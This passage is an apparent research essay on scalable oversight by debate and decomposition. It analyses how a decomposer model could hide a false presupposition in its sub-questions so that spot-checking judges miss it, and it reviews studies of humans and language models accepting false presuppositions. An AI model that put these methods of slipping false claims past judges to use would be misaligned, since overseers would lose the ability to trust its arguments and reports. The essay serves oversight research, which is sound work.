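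Li and colleagues' majority claim about published papers is robust if Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single misreported paper is enough to reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

This conclusion greatly reduces what researchers had hoped debate could do. Irving and colleagues had shown that, if both debaters play perfectly, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real models to have that, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's compact internal understanding of a subject could take its place, and that the model would spell out only the parts of a vast argument that its opponent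 disputed.

They came to think this hope was too optimistic. They say that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly the claims with a proof short enough to write out and check. Debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but not arguments too long for the debaters. If the developers can check that many steps, they could have both debaters write out their full arguments, then check every line with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

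Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no sufficiently small or robust argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer yet be unable to write, in a reasonable time, a case for it that a layperson could check step by step. Her confidence may rest on concepts and instincts built up over years. A model that has learned from huge amounts of data would be in a similar position.

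### Decomposition without an opponent

A reader asked how the problem would affect iterated amplification, in which a model answers the sub-questions and nobody argues against it. According to the reply, which is only a sketch, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the entire tree, someone looking at the result can't always tell a bad decomposition that led to a wrong answer from a good one that led to a right answer.

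The factoring example shows how this could happen. Suppose a decomposer splits the question about RSA-2048 into 1,024 intervals and asks whether each one contains a prime factor. The model can't work out the answers, but "no" is the best guess for nearly all of them, since at most two intervals contain a factor. If it answers "no" every time, at least 1,022 of its answers are correct, but the combined answer is wrong. Even a checker who knew the factors would have about a 98% chance of finding no errors in ten randomly chosen answers.

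The decomposer in this example need not be trying to deceive anyone. It could choose the intervals simply because they cover every possible factor. The sub-questions are a good way to split the problem if the answers are right, but they replace a question that the model could answer quickly, by running a primality test, with a thousand that it can't.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

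Another reader suggested that, instead of looking for the flaw, the honest debater could start a debate about whether her opponent's argument was obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that she might not be able to justify her suspicion. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it to a layperson. An argument can therefore look suspicious to every expert and still cause trouble if they can't explain to the judge what is wrong with it.

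In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater says that, in her experience, physics problems like this one are usually easier to solve using energy than using forces. The other says that in his experience forces work better. In principle, they could settle this by splitting all the past problems into two halves, arguing about how well each method did in each half, and repeating the process until they reached a single problem. But a model doesn't keep a record of how well each method worked on each piece of its training data. Neither debater could say which half contained the false statement, so the debate about suspicion would run into the original problem.

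A third reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in plain language at the start, so each could quote the other's unsupported or contradictory passages. The authors thought the suggestion was good and close to how they would run debates in practice. But it works only when the full argument is short enough to write down, so it doesn't let debate handle the larger class of questions they had originally hoped it would.

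Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to build in most subjects. In the discussion of "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments", one commenter points out that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with factors of a large number, but a liar in another field might soon contradict himself. The reply was that weaker forms are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best design for a part can offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, an opponent with more time or computing power could win by finding it. Factoring is harder to deal with because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

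## How a false assumption could escape a spot-check

The forty questions about the bridge involve no difficult reasoning. Anyone who opens the inspection log can count eight cables, so the flaw is far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Yet a spot-check could still miss it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The decomposer writes the sub-questions.
2. Judges usually accommodate whatever a sub-question takes for granted.
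3. No sub-question on the list asks whether the false claim is true.
4. A random sample contains only questions from the list.
5. No opponent gets a judge to rule on the false claim.

If all five hold, judges can read every measurement correctly and still accept a conclusion that rests on a false claim.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole strategy, in which a model hides a false claim in the wording of its sub-questions and judges check a sample of them. Experiments can measure how often judges accommodate false assumptions, and a sample comes from the list by definition. The rest of the case depends on the rules of the particular scheme and is supported only by argument.

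### Who writes the questions

Some schemes never let the model choose the questions. The conference organiser in Zhang and colleagues' example writes her own list of requirements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a check with a single model and no opponent, where a program agreed in advance determines every question for the human oracle. The model runs the program and commits to a record of the questions and answers, so that it can't change them later. It also has to prove that these are the questions the program generates, which prevents it from rewording them. A dishonest model can still lie about the answers, so the checker opens a few random entries and compares their answers with the oracle's.

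But people rarely have such a program for open-ended work. In Li and colleagues' proposed protocol, Alice invents the sub-claims as the debate proceeds. Christiano and colleagues also expected people to delegate the search for useful sub-questions to a capable model.

Keeping a person in charge of the questions helps but may not be enough, because a model's answers can steer what the person asks next, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model keeps referring to "the inspection of all the cables", an organiser could easily repeat the phrase in her next question. Their remedy is to run a reference check with a fixed probability in each round, for example on a requirement drawn at random from the original list. This works only if somebody wrote a complete list before the conversation began.

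### Why a judge might let it pass

If a question assumed that a bridge had been completely inspected, people in ordinary conversation would probably accept the assumption. But developers can warn judges that the questions may be misleading and reward them for finding errors.

Ought's experiment with film reviews is somewhat encouraging. The judges' pooled estimate fell below 25% for at least one step in nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, but in only one of the 24 arguments for true claims. But the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimates were mostly above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. These figures are about weak evidence in general, so they don't show how often judges notice a false presupposition.

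Training could also make the assumptions harder to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If a decomposer is rewarded whenever judges accept its conclusion, training would reinforce the wordings that judges don't challenge, even if the model never planned to deceive anyone. People could therefore notice a smaller share of the false assumptions in a trained decomposer's questions than in ordinary text. Testing this prediction would require training a decomposer in this way.

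### Whether the answers add up

The premise most open to attack is that nobody asks about the false claim. A sensible scheme would have someone check whether correct answers to the whole list of sub-questions would settle the original question. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a decomposition is valid only if correct sub-answers lead to the correct overall answer, and people must be able to verify this easily. A debater who proposes a decomposition that fails this test loses immediately. Barnes and Christiano used a "meta-debate" for the same purpose, because a dishonest debater could otherwise make several true claims that are misleading when taken together.

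In the bridge example, such a review should expose the missing premise about coverage, but the wording of the questions can also interfere with the review. Suppose the reviewer reads the forty questions strictly, so that a "yes" to any of them implies that all the cables were inspected. The list then seems to provide the coverage she needs. But the judge who received the question about cable 3 has read it loosely, as a question about the log, and has answered "yes" because the tension is within the limit. Both readings are reasonable, but the argument succeeds only because the two people read the same words differently. If both read loosely, the reviewer would see that nothing on the list establishes coverage, and if both read strictly, the judge wouldn't answer "yes".

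No experiment has tested this explanation. A reviewer who counted the cables on the list would also find only eight. Counting them is easy with forty questions but much harder with forty thousand.

There is some evidence that people miss gaps of this kind even in short arguments. Some of Ought's judges saw a claim together with all its sub-claims and had to say how likely the claim was if the sub-claims were true. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. One of its four sub-claims was that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. The judges overlooked that none of the sub-claims showed the political statement was what pleased the reviewer. In fact, the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

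Nine arguments for false claims passed under one way of pooling the estimates. Ought attributed eight of these failures partly to judges not noticing that key evidence was missing. Nine is a small number, and Ought chose its pooling rules after seeing the data. The missing evidence also wasn't always an assumption built into the wording. Still, checking whether the steps added up was evidently not easy, even though these arguments were short.

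### What a random sample can reach

Auditors face a similar limit when they check a company's accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, gives the example of receivables, the sums customers owe a company. An auditor can ask the customers listed in the accounts to confirm every recorded debt, but this "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables". A larger sample of recorded debts doesn't help, because it still excludes the unrecorded ones.

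The comparison with smuggling is only partly right. An unrecorded debt appears nowhere in the accounts, but the false claim appears in all forty bridge questions, in the words "the inspection of all the bridge's cables". The list has no question about coverage, but every judge who receives any of the questions will read the claim and have a chance to object.

### An opponent who knows the answer

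An opponent who has read the log doesn't need the sample, because she can tell the judge that nobody inspected four of the cables. The last premise holds automatically in the single-model schemes, which have no opponent. In a debate, it depends on whether the rules let her make this point to the judge.

Under the rules of Ought's experiment, the expert who argued against a claim could only quote from the review. In the case of the Chinese film, no short passage stated that the evidence for the political statement was missing, so the expert couldn't point out the flaw.

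Li and colleagues' protocol gives the opponent, Bob, two moves. He can show that Alice's decomposition is too sensitive to errors in individual sub-claims, or he can draw one of her sub-claims at random and continue the debate there. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false, which is a major advantage against obfuscated arguments. But if he knows that a shared assumption is false, he has no separate move for challenging it and has to rely on the earlier requirement that people verify the decomposition. The assumption may therefore never reach a judge, even if Bob is honest and knows it is false.

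### Forty chances to object

With no effective opponent, everything depends on how often judges object. The following numbers are illustrations for the bridge case, not measurements.

Suppose first that the decomposer is open about coverage and adds a forty-first question: "Did the inspectors examine all twelve cables?" A judge who receives this question opens the log and gets the answer right 90% of the time. Eight random checks include it with probability 8/41, so they expose the false claim with probability

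8/41 × 0.9 ≈ 18%

Now suppose that the decomposer hides the claim in the wording of the other forty questions instead. Let *a* be the chance that a judge who receives one of them challenges the assumption. If each judge's decision is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of eight judges challenges it is

1 − (1 − *a*)^8

This comes to 34% if *a* is 5%, and 8% if *a* is 1%. Hiding the false claim and stating it are equally risky for the decomposer when *a* is about 2.4%. Above that rate, stating it as an ordinary question is less risky, since the question might not be drawn.

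Putting an assumption into every question therefore has a drawback for the decomposer. The drawback grows with the length of the list, because a single open question becomes less likely to be drawn, while a shared presupposition is in every draw. If a list had a thousand questions plus one that asked openly about coverage, eight checks would reach that one less than 1% of the time. If all thousand questions instead presupposed coverage, and the chance *a* of exposing the assumption in any one check were only 1%, eight checks would expose it about 8% of the time.

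Developers could try to raise *a* by telling judges to challenge anything that looks unsupported, but suspicious judges will also challenge some of the harmless presuppositions that every question has. Zhang and colleagues show that each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If judges wrongly challenged 2% of sound questions and one challenge was enough to reject an argument, they would reject about 15% of sound arguments over eight checks.

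This kind of spot-check comes with no guarantee, because Zhang and colleagues' bound holds only if there is a known limit on how often a check can pass a false claim, whatever the model writes. The organiser's complete list provides that limit for the conference schedule. There is no similar known limit on *a*, which depends on what judges notice in wording that the model chose.

### When every judge has the same gap

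The formula for eight checks assumes that the judges fail to object independently of one another. This is unlikely if they all fail for the same reason, for example because none of them knows how many cables the bridge has and the log doesn't include the number.

Let *s* be the chance that no judge would ever object, however many you asked. In the remaining cases, let each judge object independently with probability *b*. The chance that *m* checks expose the assumption is then

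(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *b*)^*m*)

The second part can't be greater than 1, so the chance of detection can't exceed 1 − *s*. If there is a 90% chance that all the judges lack the necessary knowledge, a spot-check will expose the assumption at most 10% of the time, even if it covers all forty questions.

A developer could easily miss the problem in a small trial. Suppose that *s* is 90% and *b* is 50%. Averaged over many cases, a single judge then objects 5% of the time, the same rate as an independent judge when *a* is 5%. The two situations therefore look identical if the developer runs only one check, though more checks would show a large difference.

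| Questions checked | Detection if judges are independent | Detection if judges share a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 10% |

Hiding the claim is now clearly better for the decomposer. With eight checks, the open question about coverage would still expose it 18% of the time, assuming a direct question prompts the judge to find out how many cables there are. With five or more checks, stating the claim is riskier than hiding it could ever be.

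The PCAOB standard describes the same limit for auditors. An auditor who doesn't recognise a misstatement in a document will miss it even after examining every item. The standard calls this "nonsampling risk", because a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests whether language model judges notice an invented sentence at the end of an AI agent's reply to a customer. One judge, which could see every step the agent had taken, caught one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts in total. Its overall detection rate was 18%. At that rate, the formula for independent judges gives eight checks about an 80% chance of catching an invented sentence. For the three sentences the judge nearly always missed, the formula gives eight checks only about an 18% chance, and even that is too high if the judge makes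 the same mistake on every attempt.

These sentences asserted their claims openly rather than presupposing them, so the rates don't carry over to the bridge. But the pattern matters for any scheme that uses one model to imitate a human judge, because every spot-check then goes to the same model. *trajectory-judge* warns that when several samples come from one judge, "a miss that every sample shares survives any vote".

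Human judges may be less alike. Ought's judges disagreed widely, which is hard to reconcile with all of them having the same gap in their knowledge. But they shared a general tendency to believe claims, and people who disagree about many things can still all lack the same fact.

Chen and colleagues suggest handling human error by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Voting works if most people are right and the mistakes are scattered, but it can make things worse if only a minority notices a problem. Suppose five judges receive the same bridge question and each independently has a 20% chance of challenging its assumption. There is a 67% chance that at least one will challenge it but only about a 6% chance that a majority will, so a majority vote would usually discard the objection. Rephrasing could help a great deal if someone else removed the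 opening words, but it would do little if every version still mentioned "the inspection of all the bridge's cables".

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, separates random errors from systematic ones. Asking more questions can average out random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about some questions, the scheme has to ask different ones. The post considers assuming that people are wrong about only a small fraction of questions, but points out that this fraction depends on which questions are asked. People might make few mistakes on the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters learn to send them unusual ones that they often get wrong. A decomposer has the same opportunity because it writes its own questions.

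Judges' outside knowledge may also not keep making up for the wording. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In the bridge example, a judge who knew about the four uninspected cables would object, but a scheme can't count on such a judge if the model generally knows more about the subject than the people checking it.

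### Shared presuppositions and obfuscated arguments

The forty questions differ from an obfuscated argument because none of the listed answers misreports a measurement, and an opponent who reads the log knows exactly what is wrong.

The second difference matters most. The honest debater can point out that the inspectors examined only eight cables, and can prove it in a minute. Even an honest debater who didn't know where to look would have only one assumption to investigate, instead of the 1,024 leaves in the logic example. A shared presupposition that the honest debater can name is therefore not an obfuscated argument.

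*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that in classic debate protocols, debaters lose if they can't identify a flaw in their opponent's argument. An obfuscated argument can win under this rule because finding its flaw would take too much computation. A shared false assumption can also win, but only if the judge misses it and the rules give the opponent no way to raise it. Better rules or better-informed judges could fix that without any increase in the opponent's computing power.

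Some shared assumptions may be impossible for either debater to check. For example, the design documents might state the wrong limit, and no other record might exist. The debaters would then disagree, or be equally uncertain, about one identifiable fact, so the judge could see what the conclusion depends on and decide how much to trust it. The judge can't do this with an obfuscated argument, because it has too many possible weak points to consider one by one.

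### Many small assumptions

The situation changes if the decomposer relies on many different assumptions instead of one. Suppose that the inspectors did examine all twelve cables and took five measurements of each, which makes sixty readings and sixty questions. Each question takes five things for granted:

- the measuring instrument was correctly calibrated;
- the cable is made of the grade of steel that the limit applies to;
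- the spot that the inspectors measured is representative of the cable;
- the weather was within the range that the limit allows for;
- the reading in the log belongs to the cable named beside it.

That gives 300 assumptions. Suppose two are false. The rust measurement for cable 7 came from an unusually clean spot, and the tension logged for cable 11 came from a different cable. Both cables are in fact outside the limits.

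The debaters have only the log and the results of a test in which lorries parked on the bridge. Both can calculate from the sag that at least one cable must be too weak. The calculation doesn't show which, and they can't explain the calculation in a way the judge could follow.

This meets the conditions that Barnes and Christiano set out. The honest debater can say only that each of the 300 assumptions has a small chance of being false. So presuppositions split in this way are an obfuscated argument whose flawed steps don't appear on the list.

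Leaving them off makes the flaws even harder to find. In the logic example, a judge with enough time could find the false leaf by checking all 1,024. Here, a judge could check all sixty answers against the log and find them all correct.

Random checks are also less likely to expose a false assumption that affects only two of the sixty questions than one that all sixty share. Eight random checks have a 25% chance of including at least one of the two affected questions. If the judge who receives such a question has a 5% chance of challenging the assumption, the overall chance of exposing it is only about 1%, compared with 34% when every question carries it.

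| | Shared presupposition | Split presuppositions | Obfuscated argument with every step listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw on the list? | Not as a question, but the wording of nearly every question contains it | Not as a question; the wording of a few questions contains it | Yes, as one or a few false steps |
| Who can locate it? | An opponent who knows the facts | Neither debater | Neither debater |
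| What does more sampling do? | Helps quickly if judges object independently, but can't overcome a gap they all share | Helps slowly, and only if judges investigate the assumptions | Helps in proportion to the share of steps checked |

Whether split presuppositions count as an obfuscated argument depends slightly on the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the flaw as a false sub-claim, which suggests that the false step is one of the listed sub-claims. The safety case sketch describes only a flaw in the argument that neither debater can feasibly find. This wider definition fits better because the honest debater faces the same difficulty wherever the flaw is.

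The two kinds can also occur together. A long argument might depend on one false assumption that any informed opponent could name and on hundreds of other assumptions that nobody has checked. Removing the false assumption would improve the argument, but it still wouldn't be safe to trust.

### What it costs to list every assumption

One could reply that split presuppositions aren't a separate problem, because if the decomposer has to turn every assumption into a sub-question, the false ones will be on the list like any other false step.

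This is right as a point about classification. Listing the assumptions turns the sixty bridge questions into 360, two of which have false answers that neither debater can locate. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. A judge can now check any of the assumptions directly, but no one knows which ones are false.

Listing the assumptions separately also spreads the judge's attention more thinly. Eight random checks out of 360 have about a 4% chance of including a false answer, compared with 1% when the assumptions were hidden and judges rarely challenged them. Eight checks of the original questions would have a 25% chance of finding a flaw if judges investigated every assumption behind each question, but that would take six times as much work per question. To have an even chance of finding a flaw, perfectly accurate judges would have to check 106 items on the long list, or eighteen of the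 original questions with all their assumptions, which comes to 108 items.

The real list could be shorter than 360, because some assumptions are duplicates. The grade of steel is the same for every reading on a cable, so twelve questions can replace sixty. But the list could also be longer, because the new questions have presuppositions of their own. "Was the gauge correctly calibrated before the reading on cable 11?" presupposes a gauge and a reading. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses a language model to extract presuppositions from questions, with instructions stating that every question has at least one and may have several. Someone has to decide when to stop, and judges may again accommodate any assumption still unlisted at that point.

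When the sub-questions share a presupposition, the same requirement adds only one question to the list, taking it from forty to forty-one. Because the other forty all depend on that question, a judge can answer it every time instead of leaving it to chance. With the 90% accuracy assumed earlier, the judge would then catch the false claim nine times in ten.

The length of the list also affects protocols that measure how fragile an argument is. Li and colleagues measure how easily a rule for combining answers could hide a single mistake. For Alice's two-thirds majority of published papers, their measure is 4. When every answer on a list has to be "yes", it equals the length of the list. The chance of catching a false claim in one round is at least one divided by this measure.

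For the bridge with sixty questions, 360 things have to be true for the conclusion to follow. The measure is only 60 because it can't include the 300 that nobody listed. That suggests at least a one in sixty chance of finding the flaw, but the real chance is zero if the judge checks only the readings against the log.

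## Whether judges notice false assumptions

Eight spot-checks of the forty bridge questions could expose the missing inspections almost every time or almost never, depending on how often a judge who receives the question about cable 3 asks whether anyone inspected all the cables. Psychologists have run experiments on questions with false presuppositions for about fifty years, and computer scientists have recently run similar ones on language models. The experimenters weren't trying to get a false conclusion past a judge, so their results are only a rough guide to debate.

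### The barn that wasn't there

In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a short video of a car accident. She then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on a country road, although the video contained no barn. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, she asked all the students whether they had seen a barn. Of those whose earlier question had mentioned one, 17.3% said yes, compared with 2.7% of the others.

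Perhaps just reading the word "barn" was enough to cause this. To find out, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered five questions that presupposed something absent from the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A second group answered direct questions about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A third group got neither kind. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions, and these are the shares who wrongly said yes:

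| Absent from the film | No earlier question | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Questions that presupposed an object produced almost twice as many false reports as questions that asked about it directly. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so a direct question may have done little harm by itself.

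Even the choice between "the" and "a" can matter. Loftus describes an earlier experiment with Zanni. In it, 100 students watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions, some about "the broken headlight" and others about "a broken headlight". Students who read "the" were more likely to say they had seen the object, whether or not the film had shown it. The bridge questions use the same trigger in "the inspection of all the bridge's cables".

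Loftus suggests that people picture a scene to answer a question about it, add whatever the question takes for granted, and later report what is in the altered picture. In another of her experiments, 40 students saw eight demonstrators disrupt a class and then answered a question about the leader of either "the four" or "the twelve" demonstrators. A week later, the students asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.9. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from their question, so most weren't simply repeating it.

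These experiments measured what people believed a week later, not whether they noticed anything wrong with the question when they first read it. A student who accepted the barn when reading the question but then forgot about it would count as a "no", so the share who accepted the false presupposition at first could be much higher than 17%.

### Who wrote the question

The students in these experiments had no reason to think the questioner wanted to mislead them. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, tested what happens when people do have a reason. They showed 106 students slides of a staged car accident, then asked questions that presupposed four objects that were not in the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. For one group, the instructions added that the lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had prepared the questions. A control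 group got neutral versions, with "anything on the corner" in place of "the bushes".

Two days later, the control group reported seeing about 11% of the absent objects. Students who didn't know where the questions came from reported seeing 24%, but those who thought the questions came from the lawyer reported only 14%. In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read an eyewitness account that contained the presuppositions. The rate of false reports was 19% in the control group, 37% when the witness was a bystander, and 26% when the witness was the driver at fault.

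In both experiments, the group with the suspect source didn't differ significantly from the control group. But each group had fewer than 40 people, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

This is good news for debate, because judges know that a debater may be lying. But a judge who receives a single question on a blank form is more like the students who didn't know the source. Telling judges that the model under examination wrote the question would take almost no effort.

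A judge can distrust a question without objecting to it. The students who distrusted the lawyer answered the lawyer's questions anyway, and nobody recorded whether they thought the bushes were a trick. A suspicious judge could likewise ignore the words "all the bridge's cables", look up the tension of cable 3 and answer yes. The argument would then pass even though the judge didn't believe the false claim.

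### Moses and the Ark

Experiments on the "Moses illusion" come closer to measuring objections, because they record how people respond as soon as they read the question. The best-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", accepting the false assumption that Moses took animals on board, although they know that in the Bible Noah built the Ark.

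Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer, but people who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021). Researchers have reproduced the illusion many times since, and *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (Beucler, 2025) calls it very robust.

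Speckmann and Unkelbach wanted to know whether people go along with the question only because they think they have to give an answer. They gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of them faulty, and offered "can't say" as one of four possible answers every time. The instructions explained that some questions might be unanswerable and that "can't say" was then the right choice. The students' answers were as follows:

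| Answer | Faulty questions | Sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer that fits the sound version | 49% | 76% |
| Another wrong answer | 3% | 6% |
| "Can't say" | 39% | 11% |
| "Don't know" | 9% | 7% |

Some students must have missed a fault because they didn't know the relevant fact. The researchers tested another 120 people, who could supply the correct name or term about 70% of the time. If the 98 students knew as much, and every correct "can't say" came from someone who knew the fact, the students still caught only about 57% of the faults they knew enough to catch.

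An objection rate of 39% would be excellent for a spot-check. If eight bridge judges each independently had a 39% chance of challenging the assumption, at least one would challenge it 98% of the time. But the students also answered "can't say" to 11% of the sound questions. If one objection were enough to reject an argument, judges like these would reject about 59% of sound arguments over eight checks.

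Some students might have confused "can't say" with "don't know", as Speckmann and Unkelbach acknowledge, so the real rate of mistaken objections may be lower. Still, a scheme needs someone to find out what each judge is objecting to and whether the objection is right, not just a count of objections.

### What helps people notice

In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach let participants win money for correct answers and lose it for incorrect ones, but this weakened the illusion only slightly. Speckmann's doctoral thesis (2022) discusses why such attempts have failed and proposes combining rewards with lessons in how to spot the faults.

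Drawing attention to the false part of the sentence seems to work better. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the results of twenty years of experiments on the illusion and related errors. In one by Brédart and Modolo, people judged whether French sentences were true. They missed the false name 9% of the time when it was in the opening phrase, as in "It was Moses who ...", and 34% of the time when the opening phrase contained a different word, as in "It was two animals that Moses ...". The first wording focuses the reader on whether it was Moses, while the second takes Moses for granted and focuses the reader on the animals.

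Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash, and 60% noticed that you don't bury survivors. Only 17.5% noticed when the question instead called them "injured" or "wounded", which presupposes that they are alive without saying so. Baker and Wagner asked people to look for false information in sentences or short paragraphs, and found smaller differences. In the paragraphs, people detected 80% of the false statements in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses.

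These results support asking about an assumption openly, because readers are more likely to examine what a sentence is about than what it presupposes. If a judge is asked "Did the inspectors examine all twelve cables?", the assumption is the only thing to consider.

Clear instructions also help. When van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans had people decide whether questions were accurately phrased, those told to put accuracy first missed 18% of the faults, while those told to balance accuracy and speed missed 33%. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that people did better when they only had to look for faults (62% correct) than when they also had to answer the questions (40% correct). This suggests giving the two jobs to different judges. However, Büttner notes that the improvement probably came from people being more willing to call any question faulty, rather than from being better at telling faulty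 questions from sound ones.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found a similar trade-off when they printed questions in a font that was hard to read. People noticed more false assumptions, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a question that had none. Making judges more cautious in general can therefore help them catch more false arguments while making them less useful for judging true ones.

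Studying the relevant facts just before the test hardly helped people notice false assumptions. In Reder and Kusbit's experiment, participants who did this answered sound questions faster and more accurately, but still missed the error in 31% of the faulty ones, compared with 35% for those who did not. Briefing the bridge judges on the inspection would not guarantee that they notice when a question misdescribes it.

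### A judge with the log open

A judge who checks cable 3 has advantages over the people in these experiments. She can take her time, and she can consult the inspection log instead of relying on her memory of a film, which makes the kind of distortion that Loftus found much less of a threat. Research cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach found that expertise weakens the Moses illusion, so a bridge engineer may do better still, but debate is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the model.

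The bridge judge's task is harder in one respect. People who fall for the Moses question already know about Noah and only have to connect that knowledge with the question, whereas she doesn't know in advance that the inspectors skipped four cables. She has to look for evidence of that, and the question gives her no reason to.

The Moses illusion also depends on the false name being similar to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, people noticed the error. One explanation, known as partial matching, is that people compare a question with what they remember and stop once enough of it fits. A judge might miss the false assumption in "the inspection of all the bridge's cables" for a similar reason, because the cable, the measurement and the limit in the question all match the log. But this is only an analogy, and she might also miss the assumption because she trusts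 whoever set the task.

The results for people therefore support only part of the premise that judges usually accommodate false presuppositions. Warnings, payment and relevant knowledge often fail to make people challenge them, but none of these experiments tested how often a careful professional with the documents in front of her would do so.

### When a model does the judging

A model that stands in for a human judge can read every question equally thoroughly, but it may also accept false assumptions. Researchers had noticed this problem by 2023, when they built CREPE and (QA)², two datasets of questions with false or doubtful assumptions.

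The largest recent test examines whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do any better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They used five queries for each claim, from a neutral question to a demand for a report that supports the claim. They took the health queries from earlier work and had a model write the others. Another model labelled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its labels closely matched the majority verdict of three people on 397 responses.

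They tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, each with little or no reasoning and with more. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by between 2 and 11 percentage points. Even so, the reasoning versions failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average. One of the false claims places the Great Sphinx of Giza east of the Nile, and the failure rates for false claims rose with the strength of the wording:

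| Wording | What the query does | False claims left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether the Sphinx is east of the Nile | 15–21% |
| Mild | Says the user has heard that it is, and asks for more | 21–31% |
| Unequivocal | Calls it widely accepted, and asks for further evidence | 24–37% |
| Writing request | Asks for help with an article confirming it | 30–50% |
| Writing demand | Orders a report confirming it | 37–70% |

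The ranges cover the six models with reasoning switched on (at the medium setting for GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Mini).

The overall average of 26–42% mixes several problems. The neutral query asks openly about the claim, so a failure there probably means that the model didn't know the answer or wasn't sure enough to disagree. The two writing queries pressure the model to do what the user wants, which a judge answering a bridge question would not face in the same way. The mild and unequivocal queries are closest to a sub-question, but they state the claim fairly openly instead of hiding it in an opening clause. Failures were more common with the unequivocal wording than with the mild wording, by between a few and about fifteen percentage points depending on the model.

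The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning included doubts. In 43%, the reasoning selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. Someone who read only the final answer would miss the doubts, which a human overseer might need to see.

Reasoning also made the models less likely to give a neutral response, and several became less accurate on claims that were partly true and partly false. This could be a problem in judging when the right response may be neither yes nor no.

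### Knowing the fact and accepting the question

If models accept false presuppositions only because they lack knowledge, giving them the missing information should solve the problem. The study of German party positions by Lachenmaier and colleagues tests this by comparing models' answers to direct questions with their answers to loaded ones. Three models each answered 882 loaded questions three times, and seven annotators classified the replies. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38.1% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 20.7% and Mistral-7B in 10.4%.

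Knowing the relevant fact helped GPT-4o reject false presuppositions, but not reliably. When it had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the presupposition in all three replies to a loaded question about that fact only 53% of the time. In the other cases, at least one reply accepted the false claim or was too vague for the annotators to tell.

One possible reason is that models tend to agree with the user. GPT-4o got 89.5% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this with people's reluctance to embarrass each other by pointing out mistakes. A bridge judge doesn't need to spare anyone's feelings, and developers could tell a model so. The researchers gave no such instruction because they wanted to see how models respond to ordinary users. A model told to look for false assumptions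 might do considerably better.

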